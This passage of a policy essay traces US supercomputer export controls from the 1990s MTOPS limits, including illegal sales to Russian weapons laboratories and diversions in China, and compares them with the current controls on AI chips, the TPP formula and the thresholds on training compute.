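Congress may have taken notice mainly because American computers turned up in nuclear weapons laboratories. In June 1997 Cochran told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, had said the country's main weapons design laboratories had five American supercomputers. Four came from Silicon Graphics, whose head had received Clinton's letter in 1993. In 1998 American investigators were still examining the company's sale to one of these laboratories, Chelyabinsk-70. Meanwhile, Russian officials said they were considering moving the computers to sites that did unclassified research.

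In July 1998 a subsidiary of IBM, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking the export laws by sending 17 computers to another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. It paid $8.5 million, the largest fine the law allowed.

Reinsch called the Russian sale an outright violation, not a gap in the rules. He was right that it broke the rules, since even the relaxed ones required a licence for a sale to a weapons laboratory. But the old system also required companies to send the buyer's name to the government before shipping, and an official would probably have recognised Arzamas-16. After 1996, only the seller's own staff were certain to check the name before shipment.

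Silicon Graphics sold a Power Challenge XL to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which announced that "all the major scientific and technological institutes across China" could use it. Cochran objected that the academy had worked on an intercontinental missile and on uranium enrichment. The academy also does a great deal of civilian science, and a single shared computer could serve both kinds of work, so a rule that divided buyers into civilian and military ones was hard to apply.

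In December 1996 a reseller in Hong Kong, which was in tier 2, sold a Sun Microsystems computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The machine was sold again before delivery, and in March 1997 it went to a buyer calling itself the Changsha Science and Technology Institute, which the reseller said it understood to be an educational institute. After American officials made inquiries, China's trade ministry said that no such institute existed, that the statements about the computer's use were fictitious, and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. Sun got the machine back in November 1997, which was a success for enforcement, but by then it had been in China for about eight months.

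Totals for China vary with the period and the method of counting. Manufacturers reported 47 high-performance computers exported there between January 1996 and March 1997, and 77 by September 1997. None of the 77 had an individual licence. They averaged about 3,100 MTOPS, compared with about 4,300 for those sent to Germany. A later figure of 603, for sales up to September 1998, is a maximum because it includes 434 sales that exporters had only announced to the Commerce Department. Reinsch said that such sales often fell through.

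### Evidence of weapons use

In June 1998 the Energy Department completed a study of how these computers could help foreign nuclear programmes. According to GAO's summary, China's programme would gain the most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines in the 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS range now that they had data from their May 1998 tests. Russia would gain less because it had extensive test experience, although fast computers could increase its confidence in its existing weapons. A country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

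This ranking complicates the political argument. The best-documented illegal sale went to Russia, which had comparatively little to gain. India drew much less attention in Congress, although it had received 19 high-performance computers by September 1997, all without individual licences. Part of the performance range that the Energy Department considered useful to India and Pakistan was also below 2,000 MTOPS, where exporters needed a licence only if they knew of a weapons project.

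In 1999, a House select committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox judged that China was already using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, and that machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might help it use stolen American warhead designs without further tests. The committee also reported that Chinese organisations developing missiles, submarines and military aircraft had obtained American machines.

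There is better evidence of who owned the computers than of how they were used. The committee acknowledged that it had little information on how China used such computers for military purposes, and its public findings identified no specific weapons calculation run on an American machine. It inferred weapons use from China's needs, the buyers' other work and the lack of inspections. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, and any government would struggle to get better evidence about a secret programme. But the committee also concluded that full three-dimensional simulations of a warhead needed a million MTOPS or more, nearly eighty times the rating of the fastest American computer licensed for China. Slower machines could run two-dimensional models, though the committee acknowledged that it was unclear exactly how useful they were for this.

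In Russia, the computers' location is strong evidence that they were used for weapons work, because the laboratories mainly designed weapons. Even there, no public account establishes what the computers calculated.

### What Congress enacted

In November 1997, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 to require exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the company had to apply for a licence. American officials also had to check every such computer on site after delivery. The president had to report to Congress and wait before raising the 2,000 MTOPS level, so the administration could no longer adjust it as quickly as the industry's products changed.

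The notice requirement returned some of the screening from exporters to the government. The administration had opposed it as unrealistic, arguing that single chips would soon reach 2,000 MTOPS and that enforcing such a low limit would divert staff from more dangerous goods. At the 1998 hearing, Reinsch held up one of these chips, an IBM design smaller than his fingernail.

The procedure nevertheless worked better than its opponents had feared. Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that agencies were answering within the ten days and objecting to about 15 or 16 per cent of proposed sales. Commerce returned most of the resulting licence applications for lack of information, and many companies did not reapply. That suggests the notices stopped some sales, though Reinsch could not tell whether those sales would have gone ahead otherwise. Companies told GAO that the requirement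 had not affected their business. A Defense Department study in November 1998 found that officials reviewing the sales assumed a buyer was legitimate when they had no information about it.

Reinsch's stronger objection was to visiting every computer. He wanted inspectors to concentrate on doubtful buyers instead of visiting machines that a trusted manufacturer had serviced two weeks earlier. He estimated the travel costs of a six-week trip covering 20 computers at $30,000 to $40,000, or at most $2,000 a visit. The computers that companies proposed to sell to China in the first nine months of 1998 cost over $220,000 each on average, so cost was a weak reason to skip the checks, and the shortage of trained staff was a better one.

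Inspectors could check whether a computer was still at its declared address, which would expose a resale like the one in the Sun case, but they could establish little about how it was used. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that a user could easily hide what the machine was calculating, and that most inspectors had no computer training. To find out, experts would have had to examine the computer's internal records, which few foreign governments were likely to allow.

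China had refused such visits until June 1998, when it agreed to permit some. Under the agreement, which the Cox committee considered useless, American requests were not binding, a Chinese ministry carried out the inspections, and no visit could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. The agreement also excluded machines shipped before it took effect and, in practice, most of those sold without a licence. As of mid-November 1998, the Commerce Department reported one completed check of a high-performance computer in China under the agreement and one pending request.

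## How the MTOPS limit wore out, and the comparison with AI chips

Congress had slowed the process for raising the limits, but processors kept getting faster. On 1 July 1999, just over a month after the Cox committee published its findings, Clinton raised the tier 3 limit for civilian buyers from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 and proposed raising the military limit from 2,000 to 6,500. Much of the pressure for higher limits came from Republicans. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, computer makers had persuaded several of them, including the Senate majority leader, to demand an increase, and Cox spoke of the need to help the industry.

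The law delayed the new military limit by six months, so it took effect in February 2000, the same month Clinton announced its replacement, 12,500 MTOPS. That replacement took effect in August, when he announced a limit of 28,000 for all tier 3 buyers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* says officials stopped distinguishing civilian from military buyers because processors of that speed had become relatively easy to get. Ten days before leaving office, Clinton raised the limit again, this time tripling it, as Wagner reported in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*.

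| Announced | Tier 3 limit, civilian | Tier 3 limit, military | Ordinary processors, in MTOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Pentium III desktops, about 1,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Intel had forecast chips above 5,000 for that year |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Pentium III, 930 to 2,630; fastest mass-market chip, 3,000 to 4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | most new desktops that year, 2,000 to 6,000 |
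| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | one Intel Itanium, 6,500 |

The pressure to raise the limit came from business machines with several ordinary processors. No desktop computer came close to the limit in these years. In August 2000 officials expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the 2002 limit matched a popular server with 32 Itanium processors. The Defense Department had refused in 1999 to let the limit rise automatically with the technology, but reviews every six months had much the same effect. Between January 1996 and March 2002 the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months.

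### Clusters and the missing security analysis

Raising the limit did not address clustering. The main finding of GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (December 2000) was that the controls could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled computers. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the tier 3 limit, from readily available parts. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had a working cluster. Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, had warned that February that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

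GAO also reported that officials and manufacturers widely agreed MTOPS was outdated because it was a poor guide to a computer's actual speed. Specialists at a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Defense Department had found that the performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of two relative to their ratings.

This criticism also applies to GAO's own figure of 70,000, which is the sum of a cluster's parts and doesn't measure how well they work together on a weapons calculation. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Still, a government with a nuclear weapons programme can probably hire enough people to do that.

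GAO also criticized the security analysis, a problem that a better formula would not have fixed. The law required the president to tell Congress about all the military uses of computers up to each new limit and how those uses would affect American security. The August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known uses. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that Clinton was freeing for civilian buyers. The report did not assess how any particular use would affect security. It relied on the 1998 study by the Stanford researchers, who still lacked information about foreign uses.

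The administration may have been right that it could no longer stop these exports. Even so, the Defense Department would have learned from the analysis which foreign advances to prepare for.

### The end of MTOPS

Critics agreed that MTOPS should be dropped but disagreed about what should replace it. One proposal was to count processors, and another was to restrict the fast network equipment that joins computers together, although other countries sold such equipment cheaply. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought no single number could work and wanted to abolish the controls. Clinton's White House said in January 2001 that it would prefer to remove most controls on hardware, but the 1997 law still required them. Colin Powell, the incoming secretary of state, told senators that "if we don't sell them, somebody else will".

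MTOPS lasted until 24 April 2006, when the Commerce Department's export office, by then called the Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced it with a measure that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the previous December. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP rated cheap off-the-shelf systems as equivalent to specially built supercomputers. CTP also gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, which ordinary chips did very fast for sound and video, and so overstated their scientific computing ability by as much as a factor of two.

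The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. It multiplied a processor's speed by 0.9 for vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. A vector supercomputer reached that limit at a peak of 0.83 teraflops, and a machine with ordinary processors reached it at 2.5. The bureau acknowledged that Chinese clusters of commodity parts were already among the world's fastest computers. In effect, it stopped trying to control what people could build from ordinary parts and concentrated on special-order machines.

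### How the rules measure an AI chip

In October 2022 the bureau began restricting the export of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it revised the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised rule rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The rate is multiplied by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers. If a chip handles several sizes, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result.

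Nvidia's H200 can do about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The strictest controls in the 2023 rule began at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200's processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The rule applied the strictest controls to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from clustering smaller chips to get around the controls. If Nvidia cut the H200 design into nine equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,760 and the same density, so the controls would still apply. Ten equal chips would each fall just below 1,600 and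 avoid the controls, but the buyer would then have to make ten chips do the work of one.

| | CTP (1994 rule) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Object rated | a whole computer | one chip |
| Credit for a 16-bit operation, compared with a 64-bit one | one half | one quarter |
| Treatment of clusters | ignores ordinary networks | density rule restricts small, efficient chips |
| Memory speed | not counted | not counted, but the January 2026 rule has a separate limit |

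TPP avoids one of CTP's flaws. If a chip doubled its speed by going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, its CTP rating would rise by about two-thirds, but its TPP rating would stay the same. The 2006 measure would suit AI chips even less than CTP, because it counted operations on 64-bit numbers, and the H200 is about fifteen times faster on 16-bit numbers. All three measures still give only theoretical peak performance.

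### Country tiers and sales to China

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration again divided the world into tiers, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Most other countries were in the middle tier, including Mexico, which had been in the top tier in 1996.

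The main change was a limit on quantity. Under the 1996 rule a company could sell a Chinese university any number of 6,900 MTOPS computers. The 2025 rule gave most middle-tier countries a default allowance of 790 million TPP up to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H200s. A limit on the total makes it much less useful to buy many weaker chips instead of a few strong ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the government never enforced it, so nobody knows how well the limit would have worked.

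In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some of these chips to China. Officials had previously reviewed license applications with a presumption of denial, but would now consider each one on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualified comfortably, while AMD's MI325X narrowly qualified with a TPP of about 20,900.

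Officials had set limits to fit particular products before, when they put the 28,000 MTOPS limit just above the speed of the machines expected in 2001. They argued then that they could not control anything slower. In 2026 they chose to allow sales that they could still refuse, and they attached conditions. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory also had to test samples, whereas exporters under CTP had needed only the manufacturer's specifications.

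In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). China had imposed import licences of its own. When it let the first deliveries through in August, it required buyers to keep most of their chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

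Chips that stay outside China can still serve Chinese companies over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that sell "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. It also requires a licence to supply them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, although buyers with American parent companies are exempt. The rule formally cancelled the 2025 tiers. The new controls restrict both the movement of hardware and access to computing power, while the MTOPS rules had barely attempted to restrict access.

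### Thresholds for training runs

Some AI rules are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, whatever chips the developer uses. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The American rule of January 2025 would have controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, for the most advanced unpublished models. The threshold was initially 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

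These thresholds count total operations, while MTOPS and TPP measure a rate. An H200 running at its 16-bit peak would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 of them would need about 12 days. A developer cannot avoid the threshold by clustering chips, because the total is the same however many chips share the work. Faster chips make that total cheaper to reach, so a fixed threshold will cover more developers over time, much as the 195 MTOPS definition came to cover workstations. Better training methods have the opposite effect, since they can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

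### The argument from precedent

James Lewis, a former American official who writes on technology policy, thinks the chip controls will fail as the MTOPS limits did. In *H200*, Lewis argues that buyers got around the old limits by combining slower chips, and that steady progress forced Washington to keep raising them. He adds that American restrictions also encouraged China to build its own chip industry, and that the new ones will strengthen it.

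The first two claims are right about the 1990s. The third is harder to accept for the computer limits. From 1996, Chinese civilian buyers could import fast American machines without a licence, and the limit kept rising, so China had little reason to replace them. The present controls are much stricter and have probably given China more reason to do so. According to James, Chinese chips dominated the country's market by August 2026. But when foreign firms can hardly enter a market, domestic firms can dominate it even if they don't make enough chips to meet demand.

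Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, take three warnings from CoCom: lists of controlled goods grow, technology leaks, and allies quarrel. They accept that the controls may have delayed the Soviet Union, and cite a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that restrictions on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But they think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb foreign technology may have mattered more, and China does not have that weakness.

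A fixed limit covers more products every year without anyone extending it, so officials had to keep raising the computer limit to stop it from covering ordinary business machines. Their repeated loosening therefore doesn't contradict the caution about growing lists. The list of restrictions on AI chips has grown in the usual way, and now includes foreign data centres and five more countries. The caution about allies applies even to loosening. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the European Union formally complained that Washington had relaxed its computer controls without consulting it.

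Defenders of the chip controls reply that ordinary processors are a poor comparison. Very few companies can design or manufacture the best AI chips, and Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, produces far less computing power than Nvidia. This is a good answer to the claim that China can buy elsewhere. But American companies also dominated the market for fast computers in 1998, and the MTOPS limit wore out mainly because they were legally selling the parts for powerful computers worldwide.

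AI chips are closer to that situation than defenders of the chip controls suggest. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 2023 rule's limit of 4,800, and the company made a slower version for China. AI chips are also hard to track. Washington has reportedly allowed individual Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, far more than the Stanford researchers thought anyone could easily track. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American policymakers are already investigating Megaspeed, a company linked to $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

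The better reason to expect a different result is the number of chips a buyer needs. As Reinsch had argued, a weapons programme might need only a few computers, so even a small leak could defeat the policy. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A few hundred chips smuggled into China are too few for that, though they are enough to run a finished model for many users.
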